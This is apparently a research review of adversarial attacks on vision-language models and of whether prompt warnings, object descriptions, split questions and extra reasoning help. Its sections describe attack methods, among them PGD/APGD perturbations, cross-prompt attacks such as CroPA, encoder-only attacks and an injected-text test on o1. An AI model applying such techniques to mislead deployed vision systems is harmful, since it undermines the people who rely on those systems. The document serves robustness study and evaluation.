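$$A_{\text{clean}}(p,s) - A_{\text{attacked}}(p',s') = \big[A_{\text{clean}}(p,s) - A_{\text{clean}}(p',s')\big] + \big[A_{\text{clean}}(p',s') - A_{\text{attacked}}(p',s')\big]$$

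The first bracket is the difference that the prompt and scoring make to accuracy on clean images. This difference ranged from less than a point to more than 20 in the experiments above. The attack affects only the second bracket, which measures the drop in accuracy on altered images.

The difference of about 51 points between Kim's 95.38% on unaltered images and the Livermore team's 44.12% on adversarial images can't be attributed to the attack alone, because the two tests used different models, prompts, scoring rules and selections of pictures. The Livermore team reported no GPT-4 score on unaltered images to use instead of Kim's.

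Ramachandran and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, though they tested ordinary image damage rather than attacks. GPT-4o scored 77.2% on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.5% on one set of damaged ones, a fall of 14.7 points. OpenCLIP fell by 17.4 points, from 84.4% to 67.0%. OpenCLIP was more accurate on the damaged pictures, and only a comparison with the clean scores shows that GPT-4o lost less accuracy.

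Using the same rule on both versions doesn't remove every difficulty, because an attack may also make a model refuse more often. Suppose a model gives these replies to 100 pictures:

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong class | 6 | 15 |
| Refused | 4 | 25 |
| Accuracy, refusals count as errors | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy, refusals left out | 94% | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 30 points under the first rule and about 14 under the second. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the loss of useful answers, while the second measures how much more often the attack made the model wrong when it did answer. A refusal may be much less harmful than a wrong label if the system can pass difficult pictures to a person.

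A prompt meant to help with attacked pictures may raise accuracy on them by five points simply because it is a better prompt for any picture. Running the old and new prompts on both the attacked and unaltered versions would show whether this is the case. A five-point gain on both would mean that the new prompt improved classification in general and left the drop in accuracy caused by the attack unchanged.

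## Warning the model that the image may have been attacked

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a warning in the prompt helps a multimodal model describe attacked photographs. Adding a sentence saying the image could be adversarially perturbed raised the caption score of LLaVA, an open model, from 12.54 to 91.46, but adding a string of random letters and digits instead raised it to 94.61.

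### Captions with a warning or random text

LLaVA joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. The team tested versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard collection. They ran three white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255: Goodfellow's single step, 100 steps of PGD, and 100 steps of APGD. APGD, the strongest of the three, is a self-adjusting version of PGD that is also part of AutoAttack.

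The original prompt was "Provide a short caption for this image." The other four prompts put something in front of it:

- a statement that the image is attacked ("Consider the given image being adversarially perturbed")
- a statement that it could be ("Given image could be adversarially perturbed")
- an irrelevant sentence about clouds drifting over a forgotten city
- a string of 50 random characters.

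The caption score, CIDEr, measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Phrases that are rare across the collection count for more. CIDEr isn't a percentage, and good captions can score above 100. The 7B model's scores were:

| Text before the request | One step | PGD | APGD | Clean | APGD score as share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
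| None (original prompt) | 95.55 | 22.84 | 12.54 | 119.02 | 11% |
| Image is attacked | 63.86 | 60.01 | 54.05 | 64.11 | 84% |
| Image could be attacked | 105.41 | 101.61 | 91.46 | 112.78 | 81% |
| Random sentence | 101.12 | 97.11 | 88.45 | 108.00 | 82% |
| Random string | 108.23 | 105.35 | 94.61 | 120.90 | 78% |

Under APGD, the "could be attacked" prompt scored three points higher than the random sentence about clouds and three points lower than the random string. The meaning of the warning probably didn't cause the improvement, because unrelated text helped about as much.

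The last column, calculated from the team's figures, also shows that the "is attacked" prompt lost the smallest share of its clean score to the attack. It looks like the weakest of the four additions because it made the model's captions much worse on clean photographs too. With each of the four additions, the model kept about four fifths of its clean score under attack, regardless of the wording.

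The 13B model's results give even less reason to attribute the higher scores to the warnings. Its score under APGD was 6.98 with the original prompt and between 111 and 115 with each of the four additions.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more closely to their inputs when the text is hard to relate to the image. That could explain the effect of the random text, but not why a relevant warning has the same effect.

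### Reworded questions

The team also tested LLaVA on 1,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 collection. Another language model, a version of Mistral 7B, rewrote each question by rewording it or making it longer. In the two "warning" conditions, its instructions also asked for a longer question and added that the image would be or could be adversarially perturbed.

These instructions went to the model that rewrote the questions, not to LLaVA. Unless the new questions happened to mention the attack, LLaVA received no warning at all. The accuracies under APGD were:

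| Question | 7B, attacked | 7B, clean | 13B, attacked | 13B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.73% | 70.00% | 33.56% | 75.39% |
| Reworded | 48.84% | 68.30% | 54.77% | 71.02% |
| Rewritten for an image that "will be" attacked | 50.68% | 69.99% | 55.56% | 72.00% |
| Rewritten for an image that "could be" attacked | 49.95% | 69.78% | 63.20% | 71.79% |
| Lengthened | 42.24% | 57.14% | 45.93% | 58.59% |

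For the 7B model, plain rewording came within two points of both "warnings", a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Only the 13B model's result of 63.20% suggests that mentioning a possible attack helps, but it is unclear what text LLaVA received.

The paper's summary of these results doesn't always match its tables. It describes rewording as better than the explicit warnings, but in the tables rewording was slightly worse in most comparisons. It also reports that mentioning a possible attack worked best, although for the 7B model the "will be" version was marginally ahead under all three attacks. The abstract attributes the improvement to rewording and warnings but doesn't mention the random text, which did just as well on captions.

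The appendix also seems to contain copying errors. At a budget of 4/255, the two sizes of LLaVA have the same PGD score to two decimal places on all six tasks. The main pattern at 8/255 is too large and too regular for a few such errors to explain, but the small differences between prompts are weak evidence.

### An attack computed for one prompt

A likelier cause of the improvement is that the attack depended on the original prompt. Because LLaVA's reply depends on the prompt t as well as the picture x, an attacker who wants to spoil the correct reply y has to choose a prompt before computing any gradient:

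$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta;\, t),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

PGD then fits the change to that prompt. With a different prompt, the language model processes the same image features in a different context, so the change may no longer work as intended.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the formula without t and don't state which prompt they used to compute the attacks. They write that they gave the attacked images to the model "along with different types of prompts", which suggests that they computed one set of images with the original prompt and reused it with the other prompts.

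The scores also suggest that the team did not recompute the attack for each prompt. With the original prompt, going from one step of PGD to 100 lowered the 7B model's caption score by 73 points. With each of the four additions, the same change lowered it by only three or four points. If the team had recomputed the attack, the extra steps should have lowered those scores much more, unless even a line about clouds is a strong defence, which seems unlikely.

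Even more oddly, APGD did more damage than PGD to the 13B model with the original prompt but less with all four additions. APGD, the stronger attack, may have been fitted more closely to the original prompt.

If a random string can bring a caption score from 12.54 back to 94.61, the image encoder's output must still contain most of the evidence about the photograph. This casts doubt on a suggestion by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who found that a larger language model was no more robust. They suggested that the attack may corrupt the encoder's output beyond what the language model can interpret.

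### Testing every combination of prompts

A researcher can separate the two explanations by computing the attack with each prompt and testing it with every other prompt. Li, Guan and colleagues did this for CLIP in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They used six templates for its class captions, including "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

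The attack was strongest when its template matched the one in use, except in one case, where the difference was only 0.06 points. But a mismatch mattered much less than it seems to have for LLaVA. With "a photo of a" in use, accuracy was 10.40% if the attacker had used the same template and 13.61% if the attacker had used one made of nonsense words. Among the three ordinary-phrase templates, a mismatch never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

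CLIP probably depends less on the prompt because the wording changes only the text that CLIP compares the picture with, not how it processes the picture. "A photo of a dog" and "an image of a dog" are nearly the same target. In LLaVA, by contrast, the attack's gradient runs through a whole language model that combines the picture with the prompt.

In the same experiment, nonsense words offered CLIP no protection of their own. When the attack was made with the same nonsense template that CLIP was using, accuracy was 8.53%, the lowest of the six results with matching templates.

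### Attacks that hold across prompts

An attacker who doesn't know the exact prompt can prepare for many. Instead of raising the loss for one prompt, the attacker raises the total over a list of prompts t₁ to t_k:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f_\theta(x+\delta;\, t_i),\, y)$$

When an attacker optimises an image against a list of prompt wordings, the optimisation favours changes that work for most of the wordings over changes that work for only one. If the list includes warnings and random strings, the attack already accounts for a defender adding one to the prompt.

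Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tested this idea and a refinement called CroPA. While the attacker computes the picture, CroPA also periodically adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model to make the attack fail. The attacker then has to change the picture so that it succeeds anyway. This covers wordings that are not on the list, including some that don't correspond to any real text. The final test uses ordinary prompts without these adjustments.

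Luo and colleagues tried to make OpenFlamingo, another open model, answer "unknown" to every prompt. An attack counted as successful only if the reply was exactly that word:

| Attack computed with | All tasks | Classification prompts | Caption prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| Ten prompts | 62% | 64% | 31% |
| Ten prompts and CroPA | 74% | 70% | 34% |

The one-prompt attack usually failed on other prompts, which supports the explanation for LLaVA's recovery. Using ten prompts nearly tripled its success, and adding more helped little. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice that of the LLaVA tests, and forcing one exact word is harder than spoiling a caption, so the percentages themselves don't apply to LLaVA. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) reports an attack that transfers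 across prompts better than earlier methods.

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weaker an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the question. InstructBLIP scored 78.00% on 32 clean photographs with 50 questions each. Attacks with the usual budget of 8/255 lowered this to 42.41% when computed on the actual questions, 54.53% when computed on 25 random questions, and 62.81% when computed on one random question, usually about something that wasn't in the photograph.

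Zhang and colleagues then attacked a different part of InstructBLIP, the component that extracts features from the encoded picture and passes them to the language model. They looked for changes to the picture that moved these features as far as possible from their original values, without considering the final answer. With this method, one random question was enough to lower accuracy to 45.70%, almost as low as when the attacker knew the questions.

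Attackers can also leave out the question when computing an attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack computed on the image encoder alone, which remained effective against several models and needed less memory and time than an attack on the whole model. LLaVA's encoder never receives the prompt, so such an attack isn't tailored to any particular wording.

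### The same warnings under a stronger attack

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) repeated the caption test with a stronger attack. They ran APGD several times per photograph, aiming at different human captions, and then used more precise arithmetic to re-attack the photographs that the earlier runs had affected least. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also uses an ensemble of APGD attacks as its harder test of LLaVA.

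Malik and colleagues tested the ordinary 7B model and versions with adversarially trained image encoders. At 8/255, the ordinary model and the version with the largest robust encoder had these caption scores:

| Text before the request | Ordinary LLaVA | LLaVA with a robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 1.95 | 46.57 |
| Image could be attacked | 3.13 | 54.52 |
| Image is attacked | 3.10 | 53.57 |
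| Random string | 2.64 | 51.77 |
| Random sentence | 3.13 | 58.22 |

The earlier recovery to around 90 did not recur. No addition to the prompt raised the ordinary model's score above about 3, while switching to the robust encoder raised it to 46.57 with no addition. The random sentence again did at least as well as both warnings, and clearly better with the robust encoder.

The paper's main text doesn't specify which prompt the team used to compute the images, but the stronger attack defeated the warning in either case. If they recomputed the attack for each prompt, the low scores would fit the explanation that the earlier recovery came from a mismatch. If they reused images computed with the original prompt, the stronger attack carried over to new wordings, which plain APGD had not done.

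Some defences reword the question more systematically. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) have a language model paraphrase the user's question several times and split each version into simpler questions. The multimodal model answers these, and a vote decides the final answer. They report consistent gains under attack and small losses on clean images. But in their illustration of the threat, the attacker computes the change to the image for the original question. An attacker who expected paraphrases could include them in the computation, as Luo and colleagues did with their ten prompts, so a fair test of the defence should also include such an attack.

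### The cost on clean images

Most pictures that a deployed model receives have not been attacked, so even a small loss on clean images can outweigh a large gain on attacked ones. In Bhagwatkar's caption test, the "could be attacked" prompt cost the 7B model 6.24 points on clean photographs and gained 78.92 under APGD. If a share p of the pictures is attacked, the gain and the loss balance when

$$78.92\,p = 6.24\,(1-p)$$

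which gives p ≈ 7%. Below that share, the warning lowers the average score. For the "is attacked" prompt, the break-even share is about 57%, because it nearly halved the clean score. These figures assume an attacker who prepared only for the original prompt, so the real case for either warning is weaker.

The drop in scores also varied between models. The same "is attacked" prompt lowered the 7B model's clean caption score by 55 points but the 13B model's by less than two. On questions, the two "warning" versions barely lowered the 7B model's score and lowered the 13B model's by between three and four points. Lengthening the questions lowered the scores far more, by about 13 and 17 points respectively.

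### Captions from LLaVA and labels from GPT-4

The LLaVA results are weak evidence about whether a warning would help GPT-4 with the Livermore pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues computed their attack on a conventional network, which takes no prompt, so their pictures were not tuned to the plain prompt. Switching to a warning therefore could not create the mismatch that probably improved LLaVA's captions. Any benefit would have to come from the warning's content or from the new prompt being better in general. The gain of roughly 5% that the Livermore team saw with GPT-4 is closer to what one would expect from those causes than a sevenfold rise would be.

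The tasks also differ. A caption such as "a dog standing in a grassy field" can earn some credit for the field even if the animal is a horse, but a classifier that answers "dog" gets none. COCO photographs also show whole scenes in far more detail than CIFAR-10 pictures, which gives the model more information to use when an attack obscures one object.

Neither Bhagwatkar's team nor Malik's tried the warnings on a commercial model. Their LLaVA results are a poor guide to GPT-4, a much larger model from another developer, because two sizes of LLaVA reacted very differently to the same warning. GPT-4 might make more use of a warning than LLaVA did, especially if it reasons at length before answering.

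An irrelevant sentence would be a useful control when testing whether a warning helps. A researcher could give a current commercial model the same attacked images with the plain prompt, with a warning, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the warning, then repeat all three on the clean versions. If the warning and the irrelevant sentence both raised accuracy by five points, the content of the warning would not explain the gain.

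## Adding object descriptions and asking about one class at a time

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of giving a model information about what a picture might contain, which a warning about an attack does not provide. One experiment added a sentence describing the object to the prompt, and the other asked a separate yes-or-no question about each possible class. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose in both, but much of the rise probably came from prompts that revealed the answer or ruled out most of the wrong ones.

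### Attacking the image encoder alone

The team tested LLaVA, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP on COCO photographs. They computed each attack using only the model's image encoder, not its language model. LLaVA uses the CLIP encoder, and BLIP2 and InstructBLIP use the related EVA-CLIP. Both encoders can classify a picture by matching it to phrases such as "a photo of a sheep", and the attack changes the picture until the correct phrase is no longer the closest match. "Normal" PGD attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. "Strong" ones could change it by up to a fifth of the range (51/255), which is easy to see.

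To classify a picture with the whole model, the team asked it to name the main object in a word or short phrase. They put the reply into the same template, so that "lamb" became "a photo of a lamb", and chose the class whose phrase was most similar. The similarity between an encoded reply u and an encoded class phrase v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

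Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Matching replies to classes this way allows for synonyms, but it also assigns a class to every reply, including "none", so the results contain no refusals.

### A description of the correct object

LLaVA first wrote a general one-sentence description of each class. The team then added the description of the correct object to the prompt and changed nothing else. This reduced LLaVA's drop in accuracy under the normal PGD attack from 39 points to 20. Accuracy fell from 87.51% on clean pictures to 48.25% under attack without the description, and from 93.74% to 73.62% with it.

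The description also helped on clean pictures, where it cut LLaVA's error rate from 12.5% to 6.3%. Under attack, it cut the error rate from 51.8% to 26.4%, so it removed about half of the errors in both cases. Halving both error rates also halves the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the description counteracted the attack in particular. Under the other attacks, the description removed between 32% and 57% of the errors.

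### The answer in the prompt

The example that Cui and colleagues print begins "Sheep have a head with two large, curved horns". A person could read that prompt and answer "sheep" without looking at the picture. The results for APGD suggest that two of the models did much the same:

| Model | Clean | Normal APGD | Strong APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 87.51% | 52.06% | 8.11% |
| LLaVA with description | 93.74% | 72.61% | 37.65% |
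| BLIP2 | 86.47% | 31.39% | 2.37% |
| BLIP2 with description | 97.67% | 87.29% | 98.43% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.89% | 22.35% | 2.18% |
| InstructBLIP with description | 88.94% | 68.74% | 89.22% |

With the description, BLIP2 scored higher on the most heavily damaged pictures than on clean ones. A damaged picture of a sheep can't contain more evidence of a sheep than the original, so the extra correct answers must have come from the text. Cui and colleagues also conclude that BLIP2 and InstructBLIP probably relied on the description instead of the picture. This would also explain why the normal attack lowered scores more than the strong one. A mildly altered sheep may look like some other animal, which conflicts with the description, while a heavily damaged picture doesn't look like anything in particular.

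LLaVA's accuracy kept falling as the attack grew stronger, so the model evidently still used the picture, but it may sometimes have taken the answer from the prompt. The team reports no test with a blank picture or a description of the wrong object, either of which would have measured how often this happened.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on unattacked photographs. The models received 1,000 questions about the photographs, together with a true or false description. GPT-4o answered 78.39% of the questions correctly from the photograph alone and 90.07% from the true description without the photograph.

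False descriptions lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later LLaVA model, from 79.45% to 28.69%. GPT-4o's fell much less, from 78.39% to 70.75%. Deng and colleagues also found that when the picture and the text led a model to different answers and it gave one of the two, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text 85.52% of the time and GPT-4o 27.09%. Models relied on the text more when they were unsure about the picture, and an attack could easily make them unsure. GPT-4o may therefore resist false text less well on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

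### Questions about the rest of the scene

When Cui and colleagues showed LLaVA an attacked photograph of two sheep, it described people sitting in a tub. Asked which animal was in the picture, it answered "None". It still correctly placed the scene outdoors and identified trees in the background. The attack had moved the image's encoding away from that of the phrase "a photo of a sheep" but left much of the information about the setting usable.

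The same pattern appeared on the VQAv2 questions, where normal PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 78.43% to 64.38%. That is a relative fall of 18%, compared with 45% when LLaVA had to name the main object. Under APGD, accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what color", and least on those beginning with "is", "has" or "can". The team concludes that an attack lowers accuracy less when the question concerns something other than the attack's target.

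Some of this apparent robustness has simpler causes. A model can guess that a cow is lying down because it is resting, whatever the picture looks like. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 71.59% to 68.77%, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the text alone is often enough to answer the question. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some answers also hardly change under ordinary image damage, however degraded the picture is.

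Models can also answer yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing. POPE, another test in the study, asks whether a given object is present, and "yes" is correct half the time. Under normal PGD, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 85.55% to 73.13%, a relative fall of 15%, but its lead over the 50% expected from guessing fell by 35%, from 35.6 points to 23.1. Under strong PGD, InstructBLIP scored 52.20%, little better than guessing, so asking whether an object is present does not by itself protect a model.

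### One question per class

The team's second method, query decomposition, consists of such questions. It avoids singling out the correct answer because every class gets its own description. For each picture, the team drew 20 classes at random, always including the correct one. LLaVA then considered each class separately. One question might describe a sheep and ask whether the picture contains one, and the next might do the same for a bicycle. The final answer is the class with the most confident "yes":

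$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; s(\text{yes} \mid x, q_c, d_c)$$

Here C is the set of 20 classes, x is the picture, and q_c and d_c are the question and description for class c. The score s comes from the language model's output layer, which assigns a value to every possible next word. The score breaks ties when the model would output "yes" for several classes or for none.

The table compares LLaVA's accuracy with this method and with an open answer, under normal PGD:

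| | Clean | Attacked | Fall in points | Fall as share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, open answer | 87.51% | 48.25% | 39.3 | 45% |
| COCO, 20 questions | 98.42% | 65.30% | 33.1 | 34% |
| ImageNet, open answer | 28.10% | 10.34% | 17.8 | 63% |
| ImageNet, 20 questions | 90.62% | 58.52% | 32.1 | 35% |

On COCO, the fall is smaller both in points and as a share of the starting score. On ImageNet, the number of points lost nearly doubled, while the share lost nearly halved. Cui and colleagues use the share, which is fairer here because a model that starts at 28.10% has few points to lose. But a smaller share could still reflect either greater robustness or an easier test.

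### Twenty options instead of 1,000

Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds or other narrow categories. If GPT-4 answers an open question with "dog", it names the animal correctly, but the answer will usually be matched to the wrong breed. This helps explain why accuracy on clean images was low (28.10%) and why a short list of options would raise it.

With open answers, LLaVA kept about 37% of its clean accuracy under attack. If that share had stayed the same, the rise in clean accuracy to 90.62% would have brought its attacked accuracy to 33.3%. So the higher clean accuracy accounts for about 23 of the 48 points gained on attacked ImageNet pictures, and the smaller relative fall under attack accounts for about 25. On COCO, these factors account for 6 and 11 of the 17 points gained, respectively.

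Even those 25 points may have little to do with robustness. An attack succeeds when at least one wrong class beats the correct one, but any given wrong ImageNet class has only a 1.9% chance of being among the 19 wrong options. Imagine an attack that pushes the correct class down to 29th place on every picture. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes would be zero. With 20 options, the model would still be right whenever none of the 28 higher-scoring classes made the list:

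$$\prod_{i=0}^{18} \frac{971 - i}{999 - i} \approx 0.58$$

That is almost exactly LLaVA's score of 58.52%, although neither the descriptions nor the separate questions have any effect in this example. The match is a coincidence, because real attacks push the correct class down by different amounts on different pictures, but the short list alone could have produced a gain of this size. The effect is smaller on COCO, which has only 80 classes, so a given wrong class has a 24% chance of being on the list.

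Cui and colleagues compared query decomposition only with the open answer. Also giving LLaVA the same 20 names in a single question, without descriptions, would have settled the matter.

### Later tests of split questions

Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison on clean pictures in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*. They gave three newer models five options per picture, either as one list or as five yes-or-no questions, without descriptions. Across six collections, asking separate questions lowered average accuracy from 78.2% to 76.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 73.2% to 70.4% for InternVL3, but raised it from 71.5% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Splitting the question therefore had no consistent benefit when the number of options stayed the same. Most of LLaVA's gain on clean ImageNet pictures is thus more likely to come from the short list than from splitting the question.

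PDA, a defence that rewords a question and splits it into simpler ones, gives more encouraging results under attack. Xu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in unusual settings. With a budget of only 2/255, PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 62.5% to 24.8% without the defence and from 75.8% to 57.0% with it. The drop was 38 points (60% of clean accuracy) without PDA and 19 points (25%) with it. When the team computed attacks on many paraphrases and sub-questions at once, accuracy with PDA was still between 53% and 55%.

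Splitting the question may not be what helped, because a variant that used less compute also reached 57.0% by asking five reworded questions and taking a vote, without splitting the question. Xu and colleagues also tried PDA on GPT-5, using adversarial images made to fool LLaVA, and accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. They don't report accuracy on clean images alongside those figures, so PDA may have made GPT-5 better at the task in general.

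Descriptions can also go into a model's training instead of its prompt. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that image encoders became more robust when their adversarial training included descriptions of an object's properties as well as its name. This approach doesn't require knowing the correct class when the model is used, so it can't leak the label.

### What a replication on GPT-4 would need

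The Livermore pictures would suit such a test because they already lower GPT-4's accuracy, whereas pictures altered to attack other encoders may not. In a 2024 supplement, Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA on COCO pictures altered to attack BLIP2's encoder at normal strength, and its accuracy fell only from 87.51% to 82.76%. Pictures altered to attack CLIP didn't lower BLIP2's accuracy at all. Transfer was stronger on Food-101, a set of food photographs, where LLaVA's accuracy fell from 31.80% to 17.24%.

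The Livermore prompt also lists all ten classes, so splitting the question wouldn't shorten the list. A researcher could test descriptions and separate questions independently with four prompts:

| | No descriptions | Descriptions of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| One question listing ten classes | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| Ten yes-or-no questions | Prompt C | Prompt D |

Comparing A with B, and C with D, would isolate the effect of the descriptions. Comparing A with C, and B with D, would isolate the effect of asking about one class at a time. Each prompt should be run on blank pictures, where accuracy should stay near 10%, as well as on the clean and attacked ones. Adding only the truck description to pictures of horses would show how often the text overrides the image.

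Prompts C and D require a measure of confidence, which is harder to get from a commercial model. OpenAI (2023) published a guide to judging confidence from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible next words. But according to Cheung's *Logprobs suggestions (#948)*, a revision of that guide, gpt-4-vision-preview didn't return them. The exact method was therefore impossible on the version that the Livermore team used. Newer models may not return them either. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reported that these two Google models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Anyone planning a replication on the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recommends, would first need to check whether they return log probabilities.

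The obvious substitute for a model's internal score is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture showed the same class as an example picture, choosing the class with the highest stated confidence gave 71.8% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the model's internal score for "yes". Models may also refuse to answer when pictures are badly damaged, as happened when *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested stated confidence on GPT-4V and two other commercial models.

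Another substitute is to raise the temperature, repeat each question and count how often the model answers "yes". Twenty repeats for ten classes and 2,629 pictures would take 525,800 requests per prompt, and as many again for the clean versions. Each share of "yes" answers would still have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, too large to separate two classes to which the model assigns almost equal probabilities.

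## Letting the model reason before it answers

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested whether longer reasoning helps a model label attacked images (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They used a vision version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning helped a little, reducing the share of attacked images that o1 mislabelled from 46% to 39%. The Livermore prompt had also let GPT-4 reason before naming a class, but that team didn't compare answers with and without reasoning.

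### OpenAI's test of o1

Most of the evidence comes from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs similar to ImageNet's, each in a clean and an attacked version. Other researchers made it in 2023 to test Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They computed the changes to the images on several other models at once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that the attack would transfer to Bard. The attacked images also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

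OpenAI also used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. ImageNet-A tests whether reasoning helps with pictures that are naturally hard to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues selected their pictures in a similar way, keeping only those that their network had mislabelled.

The prompt gave o1 the class labels, and o1 had to choose one. The researchers varied only how much computing o1 could spend on reasoning before it answered. They say the image tests, unlike their other tests, used special prompting to focus the reasoning on robustness, but they don't give its wording. This prompting may have improved even the results with the least reasoning.

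Accuracy generally rose with reasoning effort on all three sets: attacked Attack-Bard, clean Attack-Bard and ImageNet-A. The paper shows this in a graph and doesn't state the percentages. *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, a later study by McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), reports that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39%. This means o1's accuracy on the attacked images rose from 54% to 61%, or about 14 more pictures out of 200. The study adds that this accuracy levelled off far below o1's accuracy on the clean images. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack, so some of the remaining 39% may be pictures that o1 would have mislabelled anyway.

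Reasoning worked much better against attacks in text. In one task, o1 had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where an attacker had written that the answer was 42. As o1 reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. A model can identify a planted sentence and ignore it, but it can't do this with a perturbation because it only receives the perturbation as part of the picture.

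### The rich-get-richer hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, whose project Bartoldson also led, proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It holds that extra computing at answer time helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked data. A model trained both on attacked pictures and on following instructions might combine the two skills to follow an instruction about an attacked picture that wasn't in its training data. Without training on attacked pictures, a model may misread the picture so badly that more reasoning doesn't help. If the hypothesis is right, models that are already robust should gain the most from reasoning.

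To test this, the team compared three versions of LLaVA:

| Model | Training on attacked pictures | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Short extra training of the image encoder, at 2/255 | 20.1 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Throughout the training of the encoder and the full model, at 8/255 | 61.5 |

The scores average two captioning tests and two question-answering tests.

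FARE is a way to make an existing encoder more robust. As *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) describes it, the developer trains the encoder so that its output for an attacked picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. With φ₀ as the original encoder and φ as the new one, the goal is

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|^2\right]$$

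This is adversarial training with a different target. The pictures need no labels. Because the new encoder's outputs resemble those of the old encoder, a developer can put the new one into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

Delta2-LLaVA took far more computing to train. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on a huge web collection, altering the pictures during training so that unrelated captions seemed to match them. They then trained LLaVA on pictures altered to make it predict the wrong next word. Under attack at 4/255, their CLIP model labelled 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while an ordinary CLIP model got none right.

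The second step works only with a robust encoder. When Wang and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the model stopped working altogether. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports a similar failure after adversarial training of a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP. The model's average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder that an attack can disrupt so badly.

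### Step-by-step answers on Attack-Bard

McDonald's team gave each LLaVA model 30 possible labels per Attack-Bard picture, the correct one and 29 drawn at random. For a direct answer, they told the model to reply with only a single number. For a step-by-step answer, they told it to reflect carefully, describe the image in detail and then give the number. They also tested two much larger models, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

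| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, step by step | Attacked, direct | Attacked, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

For the three models without adversarial training, reasoning helped more on clean pictures than on attacked ones. LLaVA-1.5 gained 12.5 points on clean pictures and 6.5 on attacked ones, so the drop caused by the attack grew from 31.5 points to 37.5. The two adversarially trained models gained about as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones. Delta2-LLaVA gained half a point more on attacked pictures, a difference of one picture. The results for these five models therefore provide no real evidence that reasoning counteracts attacks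 in particular.

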